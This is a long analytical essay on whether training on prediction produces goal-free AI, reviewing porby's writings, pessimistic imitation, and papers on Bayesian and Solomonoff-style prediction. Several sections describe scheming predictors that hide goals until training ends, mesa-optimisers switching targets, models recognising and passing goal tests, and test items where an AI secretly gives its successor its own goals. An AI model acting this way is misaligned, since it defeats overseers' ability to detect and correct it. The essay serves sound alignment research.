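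The developers have only the imitator. One of its hypotheses is "she behaves normally until event E, and then sells the data every day". If this takes 25 bits more to describe than "she behaves normally", it has 2⁻²⁵ times the weight. Both hypotheses make the same predictions before E, so data from that period can't change their relative weights. When the agent starts selling after E, the first sale has a surprisal of about 20 bits under the imitator's predictions. That sale makes the second hypothesis much more credible, so the next has a surprisal of only about 5 bits. From then on the imitator predicts sales every day, and the total stays at about 25 bits even if the agent continues for ten thousand days.

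The theorem is about events that have never occurred in the imitator's experience, and the bound is small only if the event and the agent's goal both have short descriptions. The agent must also be capable enough to find the policy, and its reward must differ from what its designers want. These conditions are plausible for an advanced agent, since events with short descriptions are always happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found some evidence that the problem matters in practice, although they considered existing systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

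An ideal predictor of the trusted person would avoid the problem, because it would already have her true probabilities for every situation, including the one after E. A penalty measured against it would be as strict as one measured against her. Real imitators can't learn all of these probabilities from her past behaviour alone, since it includes no example of what she does after something unprecedented.

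*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a "pessimistic" imitator instead, which Cohen and others developed in 2022. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. After E in the example, the normal hypothesis gives a sale a probability of one in a million and the other hypothesis gives normal work a probability of zero, so the imitator uses both of those values. Its probabilities then add up to far less than one, and with the remaining probability it declines to act and asks a human.

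If the threshold for a plausible hypothesis is low enough, a penalty based on this imitator restrains the agent at least as strongly as one based on the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" to "Don't do anything I might never do". With this change, there may be no way to act that stays close to the imitator, so the agent must also be free to refuse. They acknowledge that a continuing need for human oversight may be a serious drawback.

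### People who build the optimiser anyway

Even a perfect predictor can be one part of a system that pursues a goal. A commenter under *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* imagined a model imitating a conversation between ten clever people at a thousand times normal speed. In one day, this committee would do about 27 years of one person's thinking. The commenter then supposed that the committee could send messages over the internet, read the replies, and work on improving its own AI. It would then come close to an AI that optimises the world, and somebody could tell the imitated experts that they want to destroy humanity.

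porby agreed. He regards an understanding of goal-free predictors as "necessary for one path to safety, but not sufficient", and thinks that even one with no hidden goals could cause a disaster in relatively few steps. He thought it at least possible to find a use for such a model that doesn't naturally drift into bad behaviour, but was not very optimistic about finding one that would also survive a company removing the safeguards three weeks later.

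The main reason porby thinks most people won't build strong optimisers is that they are hard to use. The *FAQ* argues that the stronger an optimiser is and the more complex its environment, the more likely it is to exploit whatever its user forgot to specify. If a company asks for more sales and gets a flood of fraudulent orders, its optimiser is useless as well as dangerous. Because such failures also happen in weak systems, porby expects firms to notice them early and choose something that works better. He doesn't recommend a milder optimiser either, such as a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions a person might take. He warns that with a badly chosen goal, even humanlike actions could amount to those of a tireless human psychopath.

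The argument is persuasive when the user suffers from the failure. It is much less persuasive when a system does what its user wants but harms other people, because the user has no complaint. It also weakens as developers get better at specifying goals, or at using the predictor itself to fill in what they left out. porby acknowledges that the argument gives no reason to stop worrying about people who do build strong optimisers.

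Competition adds to the pressure toward agents. A commenter under *Using predictors* thought that tool-like systems would inevitably become agents, because agents can break a problem into parts and get work done without human help at every step. porby concedes in the *FAQ* that small increases in agency are often useful, and that a system strongly optimising for a goal will beat one that is not. He replies that an optimiser's side effects reduce its value, and that the dense feedback of predictive training makes capable models easier to produce, but he does not claim that goal agnosticism removes these incentives. He gave about a 70% chance both that roughly goal agnostic designs can deliver strongly superhuman ability in a useful form and that the industry will tend to use them.

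That estimate assumes reasonably careful users. porby says that most such systems could still be disastrous if people misused them, on purpose or by accident, and that their core capabilities would warrant more caution than nuclear weapons do. When a commenter argued that no open-source version could be consistently safe because anybody could modify it, porby agreed that in the limit its developers would be handing out "end-the-world buttons".

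In another comment under the 2023 *FAQ*, porby put his probability of doom, meaning an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, at about 30%, and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse. That leaves about 6 to 8 percentage points for everything else, including a predictor that turns out to have goals. The commenter he was answering feared that only a powerful maximiser could permanently keep such systems out of the wrong hands, which would bring back the problem of giving a maximiser exactly the right goal. porby agreed that something strong would be needed, but he expected a system that accepts correction to be strong enough and to arrive before dangerous optimisers became common.

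## Whether training on prediction would produce a system without goals

porby defines an ideal predictor as having no goals in the world, but that definition doesn't determine what stochastic gradient descent (SGD) will produce in a real network. Many different networks can reach almost the same loss on the same text, so porby needs a separate argument about training. Training scores every prediction immediately, and a preference that the network acts on regardless of its input will make some of its predictions worse. SGD weakens the preference where it raises the loss and strengthens it where it lowers the loss, so the preference survives only under the conditions in which it improves prediction.

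### Chess and antichess

The *FAQ* illustrates this with a network that learns to predict two players. One plays ordinary chess and the other plays antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Suppose White can give away the queen in some position. The chess player does so 1% of the time and the antichess player almost always. A network that has not fully separated the two players might give the sacrifice a probability of 10% in a chess game. This adds 0.10 bits to its average loss in that position, and SGD lowers the probability. In an antichess game, the same tendency to predict the sacrifice is correct, and SGD strengthens it. The network reduces its loss by making the tendency depend on which game it is reading.

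The correction shrinks with the error. In a standard language model, the average push on a symbol's raw score (before the model converts scores to probabilities) is proportional to the predicted probability minus the true one, here 0.09. Once the network gives the sacrifice 1.1%, that difference is 0.001, and the error adds about 0.00007 bits to the expected loss. SGD still pushes against an error this small, but the noise from training on random samples of text can hide the correction.

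With broader data, a preference can make predictions worse in more situations, and fewer preferences are common to all the agents in the data. A stronger predictor can also distinguish more situations, so it can apply each preference only where it fits. He concludes that the probability of an unconditional preference arising gradually within the training distribution is "effectively zero".

The lack of a shared preference shows only that a network cannot inherit a common preference from its sources if it reproduces them all accurately. A preference could also come from the way the network learned, and training would select against it only if it made predictions less accurate. Some preferences would not. For example, a network might favour one brand of tea only in documents dated after 2060. If the training text contains no such documents, the preference doesn't reduce accuracy during training,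 so SGD doesn't select against it.

### A predictor that reasons about consequences

Some alignment writers expect training on prediction to produce a goal-directed system. They reason that a predictor with limited computing power must choose which parts of its input to examine, which calculations to do first and when to stop. Training favours the choices that lower the loss, so a strong predictor acquires a general ability to find whatever means improve its predictions. If it then became able to take over other computers, or to make a forecast come true by announcing it, using these means would be a natural extension of what it had learned. It would not need practice, because a sufficiently general reasoner can work out what its outputs would cause even if it was trained only on fixed text. These writers admit that a general predictor need not behave this way, but they expect it to by default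 until someone finds a reason against it.

Critics answer that training does not reward steering. Write ℓ(μ, m) for the average loss of predictor μ on data that people collected while using predictor m. If μ produces its own data, a small change to μ affects the loss in two ways:

dℓ(μ, μ)/dμ = ∂₁ℓ(μ, μ) + ∂₂ℓ(μ, μ)

The first term is the effect of changing the predictions, and the second is the effect of changing the data. SGD on existing text follows only the first. In the earlier example, announcing p makes an event's probability 0.3 + 0.5p, and the honest forecast is 0.6. At 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is −0.29 bits per unit of probability. SGD would leave the forecast unchanged, whereas a system that followed both terms would raise it.

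This reply explains why training does not teach steering directly, but it does not rule out that training could produce a system that steers. A reasoner that cares about both terms can make exactly the same predictions on fixed text, and so get the same training loss, as one that cares only about the first. While it is weak, it knows no way to influence the world. Once it is strong enough to find one, it may also realise that it should wait until training is over before using it.

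The critics respond that equal loss is a poor reason to expect this particular system, since a network that predicts well in training and then crashes, or prints a picture of a paperclip, has the same training loss. That is true, but the supporters think general goal-directed reasoning helps a network predict, and nobody thinks that about a tendency to crash. The disagreement is about whether such reasoning brings with it an aim that extends beyond the current prediction. A narrow program can do goal-directed reasoning without such an aim, as a route planner does when it compares thousands of routes without seeking a faster computer. Nobody has shown whether the same would be true of a general program.

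Even a predictor whose only goal was to minimise its regret could cause trouble. Regret is the gap between the predictor's own loss and the lowest loss that any available predictor could have achieved. An already excellent predictor would gain nothing by making the text easier, because that lowers both losses. But it could bring its regret to zero by filling its input channel with random noise, which no predictor can forecast better than chance. The critics reply that SGD would not produce this behaviour, because as long as some pattern remains in the input, training rewards the network for finding it and not for adding noise.

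### Schemers that are not yet good at it

The critics' best argument is that before SGD could produce a reasoner that reliably distinguishes training from use, it would produce one that sometimes confuses them. This earlier reasoner would occasionally try to influence the world during training, which would make its predictions worse, and SGD would weaken whatever caused the attempts. SGD could in principle make it better at hiding instead, but giving up the attempts is a simpler change than learning when to make them. porby argues similarly in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* that the earlier versions of a dangerous optimiser would not be aware enough to conceal themselves.

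The argument requires the schemer to develop in small steps and to lose accuracy at each one. Suppose it mistakes training for deployment once in a thousand predictions, and each mistake adds five bits of loss. Its average loss rises by 0.005 bits, and SGD has many chances to correct the mistake over trillions of training tokens. If it makes the mistake once in a billion predictions, and each training batch contains four million tokens, only one batch in 250 includes a mistake. Even in that batch, the mistake is one of four million predictions that determine the update. Meanwhile, the schemer's reasoning ability could be lowering the loss in every batch.

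SGD can still keep the ability and remove the aim if they depend on different weights, because it computes the effect of each weight separately. This is harder for an evolutionary method that scores whole networks, since a small harmful part can survive alongside a large useful one. porby suggests that mesa-optimisers, processes inside a network that search for ways to reach an objective, might therefore develop more easily under such methods.

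A sufficiently cautious schemer would never be penalised, because it would predict honestly whenever it was unsure. But its aim would then have no effect during training, so SGD would not reinforce it either. The aim could persist only as a by-product of something useful. porby thinks this is unlikely in an ordinary language model, because training tends to remove whatever does not help prediction and use the capacity for something that does.

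### A search process with a replaceable target

The *FAQ* suggests that if a predictor does turn against its users, the most probable route begins with a useful mesa-optimiser. In this scenario, SGD builds one general search process and gives it a different target for each input, because this is the best way to predict many kinds of text. Further training strengthens the process until a large share of predictions depends on it. Eventually it becomes able to recognise that it is in training, although it does not yet use this ability. Its target then switches from "predict this text" to some other goal, with accurate prediction as a means of surviving training. The switch happens too quickly for SGD to reverse it.

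porby doubts, to begin with, that prediction would converge on a search process whose target is so easy to change. This is the least certain of his three doubts. A single process that serves many kinds of text saves space, and its target must change with the input if it is to predict both a chess player and a lawyer. But it might only ever accept targets of the form "find the likely continuation", in which case changing the input would not give it a goal in the world.

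He also doubts that the switch could happen too quickly for SGD to prevent it. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so either a very small change must be enough to replace the goal, or each intermediate version must predict at least as well as the one before. The first possibility is hard to exclude without knowing how the network represents its target. If the target depended on a few activations, a small change in the weights could have a large effect.

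His remaining doubt is whether the altered process would still predict as well as before. Besides predicting the text, it would have to pursue its new goal and decide whether it is in training. This extra work might be small, though, because knowing where a passage came from already helps with predicting it, so the network may have most of what it needs to recognise its training text.

In *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby suggests that the other goal could come from a process inside the network that receives much sparser feedback than the network as a whole. Training grades the network on every token, but an internal process may take many steps before it affects an output. It could then learn to value intermediate steps, as a game-playing program does when it gets a reward only at the end. SGD would keep the process because it helped with some predictions.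 As the process grew more capable, it might deliberately take over other predictions, so that the network would also rely on it after training.

porby considers this path unnatural because it requires so many things at once. The process must outperform its rivals, have enough room to plan beyond a single run of the network, and learn to hide its goal at about the time it acquires one. He wanted people to try to produce the failure in small networks, but was unsure how to do so without contrivance. A demonstration in a contrived network would at least show whether SGD can preserve a hidden goal, even if it revealed little about how often one arises.

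### Where the grading runs out

porby expects a predictor's output to become increasingly meaningless on inputs far from its training text. Agent-like behaviour may still appear in isolated cases, but he sees no reason for those cases to share a goal unless a single deceptive process produces them all. He also expects that a network trained to imitate a deceptive agent, using only examples in which the agent behaved well, would lose most of the deception, because nothing in those examples implies it. The lack of examples that lets a hidden goal survive in the original also makes the goal difficult for a copy to acquire.

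Transformers complicate the claim that every computation serves the current prediction, because activations at one position are available at later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations of why those activations help later. The network might compute something only because it will be useful later (pre-caching), or the features that help the current prediction might also help later ones (breadcrumbs). To tell these apart, they trained some networks "myopically", deleting the part of the gradient that flows from the loss at one position back to the computation at earlier positions.

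The paper's artificial task gives the network a series of random numbers. Usually the correct answer is the current number, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to calculate each one in advance. With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that a given sine is never needed. The normally trained network calculated it anyway. Its loss was 0.096 on the paper's scale, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

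Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching on ordinary language in models about the size of GPT-2. It became more important with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, so results from small models may underestimate pre-caching in larger ones. The amount also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a network's activations just before its answer contain about its activations at later tokens. This information faded after the next few tokens when the task was to produce sequences from a formal grammar, but stayed high or increased when the task was to find a path.

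This kind of look-ahead is not in itself steering. On fixed text, a later loss can affect an earlier position only through the stored activations, so SGD can train the network to store useful information but not to bias an earlier prediction. Accurate prediction may also require look-ahead, since people often plan the end of a sentence before they write the start. But these results rule out the simplest version of porby's view, in which a transformer does no computation for the sake of later predictions. He notes that a plain network without attention, which makes one prediction per run and stores nothing for the next, would fit that view better.

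The protection weakens further if developers train a predictor on text it generated, because the target is then no longer fixed. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* gives the example of an unusual generated passage that becomes the only training example for a region of possible inputs. At best this makes training unstable, and at worst a process with a goal could use the passage to shape how the network behaves on those inputs. porby proposes comparing small predictors trained mostly on their own outputs with predictors trained on fixed text, to see whether they differ in goal-seeking.

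Architecture matters because it limits the computation in which goals could develop. The *FAQ* describes a hypothetical predictor that hands each input to a simulated world full of conscious beings. A hero there spends years fighting through a labyrinth to bring back a scroll with 50,257 runes, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Training still grades only the resulting probability distribution, but a wizard in that world might guess what is going on and start pursuing his own plans. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers between input and output, which leaves much less room for goals to develop.

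Less extreme designs, such as the universal transformer, fall in between. A universal transformer can apply the same layer repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs, so it can learn procedures that gradually refine an answer. porby suspects that such designs are more likely to develop strong internal optimisers, but cites no experiment that compares them. The concern would also apply to a system that writes a long chain of reasoning if training scores only the final answer, because most of the chain is then not scored directly.

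### Looking for a goal in the outputs

porby's passage-completion test compares the endings a model writes with the real ones on many reward functions, which are rules that score a text by how well it serves some possible goal. He sets no fixed threshold for a suspicious difference, which the tester has to judge against the differences on other functions.

Suppose that 2.0% of 10,000 real endings recommend a certain company and 2.6% of 10,000 endings from the model do. If the two sets vary independently, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 200 tests. That would be some evidence of a goal if the tester had chosen this company in advance. But a search through a thousand reward functions would produce about five differences of this size even if the model had no goals, so the tester would need to repeat the promising comparisons on new passages.

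Testing for goals is difficult because there are so many possible ones, as porby stresses, and because ordinary errors can look like goals. He suggests first checking whether the model steers towards text that is easy to predict, since a predictor seems likely to acquire that goal. The overconfident predictor from the boat example, which gives "shore" a probability of 0.98 when the true probability is 0.5, would appear to steer this way even though it is only overconfident. Its average loss is 3.34 bits on real endings but only 0.16 bits on its own. A tester would have to measure calibration separately before concluding that the model was steering.

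porby also outlines more sensitive versions. At a single suspicious point in a text, a tester could sample many continuations and see which outcomes the model's choices favour. Another method uses a second network that estimates how much each possible next token would help some goal, then checks whether the predictor's errors lean the same way. This needs the true distribution, which is rarely available. For a fine-tuned model the tester could use the base model in its place, but would then have to assume that the base model has no goals. A detector trained on text from predictors conditioned to pursue known goals might also learn to recognise goal-directed bias in general.

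None of these methods is reliable against a model that recognises the test and behaves well during it. They are better suited to finding a goal before the model can hide it. No one appears to have published a run of the test. In July 2023 porby had not finished his own version, which he expected to publish under the title "An unsurprising failure to elicit model-level instrumental behavior". A negative result in small models would prove little about large ones, but he said that finding instrumental behaviour in an existing predictor would be a serious warning.

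### What models learn from text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the content of the training text alone can change how a model behaves as an AI. The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text, one on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the total. For one of these two models, the synthetic documents described AI systems choosing harmful actions in high-stakes situations, and for the other they described AI systems choosing good actions in such situations.

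Each model then answered 4,174 questions in which it was told that it was an AI assistant and given a choice of two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can give the successor either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any post-training.

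| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to questions without matching documents. The harmful examples had a much weaker effect. The experiment used both orders of the answers, so choosing at random would give 50%, and 51% is no evidence of a consistent preference for harm. The models were small, the questions allowed only two answers, and training cost too much to repeat with different random starting weights.

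Some of the difference remained after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained with good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with harmful examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

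These results are compatible with a predictor that has no goals. The questions measure what the model expects an AI assistant to do, and documents about AI systems are evidence about that. Even an ideal predictor would answer differently if its training distribution described different assistants. The experiment therefore shows how training text shapes a simulacrum, which matters a great deal if millions of people use it, but it does not show that the model has a preference independent of its input. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can explain the same outputs that researchers label "deception" or "shutdown avoidance".

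One finding conflicts with the ideal. Synthetic documents affected the base models more when they appeared only near the end of training, even though there were about a tenth as many of them. A Bayesian predictor that treated the documents as interchangeable evidence would ignore their order and learn more from the larger set. SGD gives recent text extra influence, which is an error but not a goal.

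To find a preference at the model level, researchers would have to examine text in which no AI assistant appears. If the model trained with harmful examples also skewed recipes, court reports and detective stories towards outcomes that gave AI systems more power, the preference would not depend on the character in the prompt. Tice and colleagues also gave their models personality tests, but those too began by telling the model it was an AI. They have released the models and training data, so other researchers could run porby's comparison on them.

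## How close trained language models come to the ideal

Researchers can check whether a network predicts as well as possible on some data, though nobody can check it for every possible goal. If they generate the data from sources they fully understand, they can calculate the best available prediction at every step and compare the network's with it.

### Tests with a known best answer

A program picks at random one of the two coins from earlier, one fair and one that lands heads three times in four. It tosses the coin many times, then starts again with a new pick, and a network learns to predict the results by log loss. The start of a sequence gives no evidence about which coin was picked. The network achieves the lowest loss by giving heads a probability of 0.625 and raising this to 0.65 after one head, as a Bayesian who began with equal probabilities for the two coins would. The network's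 weights stay fixed while it processes a sequence, so it has to do this updating in its activations.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the result that, whatever sources the training data come from, only the Bayesian mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each one occurs in training, minimizes log loss. A network reaches this minimum only if it is large enough to represent the mixture and training finds the right parameters.

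In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tested how close trained networks come to ideal prediction. In some of their data, the chance of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions for this data, and the largest transformer matched it on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits the transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older kind of network, did better. A Bayesian predictor should become more accurate with more data, so the transformers had learned a method that works only up to about the length of their training sequences.

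The same researchers also tried to approach Solomonoff induction by training networks on the output of random programs. They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. A perfect learner of such data would converge on Solomonoff's predictions if there were no limits on program length, running time, output or network size. Nobody can compute those predictions, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on Solomonoff's loss, which they calculated from the lengths of the programs. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks generally did better. But the limit is loose, so these results don't show how far the networks are from the ideal, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

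A network could produce the right outputs without doing anything like Bayesian inference internally. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests this on transformers trained on processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for one process, the points the observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers found a two-dimensional projection of the network's activations that closely resembled this fractal. They fitted the projection using the ideal observer's probabilities, so the result shows that the network holds this information in a simple form, but not how the network uses it.

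According to the review by Genewein and colleagues, some trained transformers can also carry out procedures that resemble gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Such a procedure is a mesa-optimiser, but its objective is to fit those examples.

### What a small average error can hide

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much of the Bayesian guarantee remains if a network only comes close to the ideal mixture. Li and Teng measure the gap by η, the expected extra log loss over a whole sequence.

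Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the ideal mixture and always occurs in one particular source, whose later bits are all predictable. A network predicts perfectly everywhere else, but after this opening it guesses at random for the next 10,000 bits. Random guessing adds at most one bit of loss per symbol, so η is at most 10,000 bits times one in a million, or 0.01 bits. On the rare source, though, the network's loss is 10,000 bits. If that source also has a weight of about one in a million, the ideal mixture's loss would be only about 20 bits.

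The average result is much better. If testers draw sources as often as training did, the excess error is at most proportional to η. If their test makes some sources up to C times as common as they were in training, the excess grows roughly in line with log C + Cη. A model can therefore score very well on broad benchmarks and still be useless on a rare task. (Li and Teng used AI tools to draft their proofs and say they checked them. The argument about the rare opening is simple enough to verify by hand.)

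This matters for porby's weaker test, which permits errors only if they serve no goal. Log loss measures the size of an error, not whether it serves a goal. The same 0.01 bits could come from deliberately misleading predictions that add 10,000 bits of loss after the rare opening, so a low average loss can't rule out a goal that affects only rare inputs. The ideal predictor avoids this problem only by assumption.

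### Do language models update as a Bayesian would?

Nobody knows the true distribution of human text, so researchers can't compare a language model with the best possible predictor of that text. They can still test whether the model's predictions have the properties that Bayesian predictions must have.

One of these is the martingale property. A Bayesian can't expect, on average, to become more confident of heads, because anyone who did should already have raised the probability. In the coin example, a Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.625 before the first toss, then 0.65 after a head or about 0.583 after a tail. Weighted by the chance of each result, these average 0.625 × 0.65 + 0.375 × 0.583 = 0.625. A predictor that moved to 0.75 after a head and 0.60 after a tail would average 0.69, which violates the property.

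In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models satisfy this property when they learn from examples in a prompt. They found systematic violations in some of the best models at the time. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss, and that the violations measure how far real models are from that minimum. The reply is correct, but it means that no violation of this kind could refute the theory.

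The test is also limited because the property holds only for a predictor that treats the order of the data as irrelevant, as it is for coin tosses. People who invent a list of coin tosses tend to switch between heads and tails too often. An ideal predictor of human text would account for this habit, so it could violate the property too. The violations are therefore stronger evidence that language models do not treat a prompt as a series of independent draws than evidence that they predict text badly.

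### The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim that training approximates the universal prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff's predictions. Their argument starts from the fact that arithmetic coding can use a language model to compress a text to about as many bits as the model's total log loss on that text, and can later use the same model to recover it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) had already developed this link between prediction and compression.

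Wan and Mei build each program from a compressed text, the number of tokens to decode, and a random seed for generating a continuation. They add up the Solomonoff weights of all their programs for a text x and call the total M̄(x). The full prior M(x) includes these programs and many others, so M̄(x) is never larger than M(x). Training lowers the log loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises M̄(x).

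The construction shows only that M̄ is a lower limit on M that rises with training. A prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and the ratio of their lower limits can be very different. Suppose M gives the text followed by 0 a weight of 0.008, and the text followed by 1 a weight of 0.002. Solomonoff's predictor then gives 0 a probability of 80%. If the values of M̄ are 0.0005 and 0.0015, both are valid lower limits, but they give 0 a probability of only 25%.

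Wan and Mei derive that M̄ and the language model make nearly the same predictions, which is expected because they built M̄ from the model's own probabilities. The same construction works for a predictor that always gives every bit a probability of one half, which does not approximate Solomonoff induction. To show that the language model does, they would also need to prove that the programs outside the construction hardly matter. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper states this as an assumption.

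The construction also leaves the model's weights out of the program lengths by building them into the universal machine. The invariance theorem allows this up to an additive constant, but that constant can be large, since seven billion 16-bit weights take up 112 billion bits. Model size matters in practical compression too. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) note that large pretrained models compress data well but do worse than standard compression software when their own size is counted. To avoid this problem, they trained much smaller transformers on text, images and sound. They found that these models could handle several kinds of data but, unlike large models, generally did poorly on kinds they had not seen in training.

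### Why human text is not a universal prior

A language model learns how often people write a piece of text, which is different from the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Thousands of websites contain the same software licence, so a model should give its wording a high probability, although no very short program produces it. A simple rule for colouring a grid of cells may fit in a few bytes but never appear in the training text.

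Developers also decide what goes into the training set. If they include every mathematics book three times, the best predictor of that set gives those books three times their original weight relative to everything else. Zenil and colleagues use this to argue that log loss by itself does not favour short programs, because whatever distribution the developers supply minimises it. They accept that a network could still learn something like a search over programs. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions even before training, which Grau-Moya and colleagues give as a reason to expect some resemblance to Solomonoff induction.

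The analogy is most useful for describing what language models do with a prompt. *LLM in-context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, a one-week project, tested GPT-2 models on 10,000 binary sequences generated by random programs. Although GPT-2 was trained on text and not for this task, it did much better than statistical models that look only at the last few bits, and nearly as well as a transformer trained on such sequences. However, that transformer had only about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues used, and larger GPT-2 models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. A commenter suggested that any method that searches a rich enough space of patterns would do fairly well, because simple patterns take up more of such a space. If so, the experiment shows that GPT-2 can represent many kinds of pattern, but not that it weighs them as Solomonoff's predictor does.

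### Twenty-six models and a smaller version of Solomonoff's mixture

Zenil and colleagues made the comparison exact by replacing Solomonoff's list of programs with one short enough to compute. Their list contains 177,591 programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as "output 1 forever" or "repeat 01". Each program is weighted by its length, and the simplest programs have about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex.

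They then compared language models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a simple predictor that estimates how often each digit occurs and ignores all patterns. If a mixture gives the KT code a weight of 0.10, then by dominance the mixture's total loss can exceed the KT code's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on any sequence, however long. The researchers tested 26 versions of openly available language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. On each model's worst sequence of 24 digits, its loss exceeded the KT code's by 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst.

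The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the arbitrary weight of 0.10. A Bayesian predictor that gave the KT code less weight would have a larger limit, so whether the excess stops growing matters more than whether it stays below 3.32 bits. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the excess settled at between about 7 and 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, as it would for a mixture that gave the KT code a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. For three other models, the excess kept growing, so they show no sign of having such a limit.

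The researchers also tested whether any weighting of the 177,591 programs could explain a model's predictions. They rejected that possibility in 80 of 91 tests, and the other 11 were too noisy to decide. However, every program on the list follows its rule without error, while people writing out patterns make mistakes or change their minds. An ideal predictor of human text would allow for this, so it would also fail the test. The results are evidence that language models do not implement this particular mixture, but much weaker evidence that they are poor Bayesian predictors of text.

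The researchers considered only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them to add up to one, which for one model meant discarding up to 83% of its probability. The results also depend on how they presented the digits. By one measure, larger models in one family seemed to behave more like the mixture, but much of this trend disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit, and they draw no conclusion about the effect of scale. Zenil and colleagues promote a rival approach that searches explicitly through small programs, and the title of their paper is much broader than a test on three digits can support.

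### What post-training changes

A developer could in principle steer a base model with prompts alone. Genewein and colleagues describe what this could achieve with an ideal Bayesian predictor. If the target is a single source that occurred in training, some prompt will make the predictor nearly certain of it. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a record of 70 heads and 30 tails brings the predictor close to that certainty. No prompt can select a source that training gave zero weight, and usually no prompt can select a mixture of sources. If half of the target sequences come from a coin with a 20% chance of heads and half from one with an 80% chance, a long record of tosses will make the predictor favour a single bias instead of keeping both possibilities open.

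Post-training avoids these limits by changing the weights. Fine-tuning a model to predict selected conversations still uses log loss on fixed text, so honest prediction still gives the lowest loss, but on a different distribution. The new data doesn't constrain what the model does with its old inputs. Li and Teng analyse the common remedy of mixing some of the original data back in. If a fraction λ of the data is new, the part of their bound that comes from imperfect training grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ) for the original tasks. This part doubles when half of the data is new and grows a hundredfold when 99% is new. With no old data, the bound provides no guarantee for those tasks.

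Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence favours the first by 60% to 40%. A model that samples its answer with those probabilities is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time. If the reward is one point for a correct answer, training pushes the model towards certainty. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI reported that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions were close to its actual success rate, and that post-training made the match much worse. This weakens porby's use of poor calibration as a warning sign of a hidden goal, because such training can cause overconfidence without one. Developers could instead ask the model to state a probability and reward it with a proper scoring rule, which would make honest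 statements optimal again.

More recent measurements suggest that post-training affects some predictions more than others. Zenil and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two models on their digit sequences. On their scale, 0 means that losses depend on program length as they do for the mixture, and 1 means that losses resemble those of the KT code.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Trained for reasoning |
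|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 30 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The changes are small, but both base models were already close to 0 and had little room to move closer. The base models had also gone through a different file conversion, which could have hidden or created a difference. Streams of digits are also very unlike what post-training usually rewards, so these results do not contradict the finding about exam questions.

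### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

In one idealised case, a model trained by reinforcement learning remains closely related to the predictor it came from. Suppose developers reward each answer y with a score r(y) and subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base model. If the base model gives y a probability of p(y), the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

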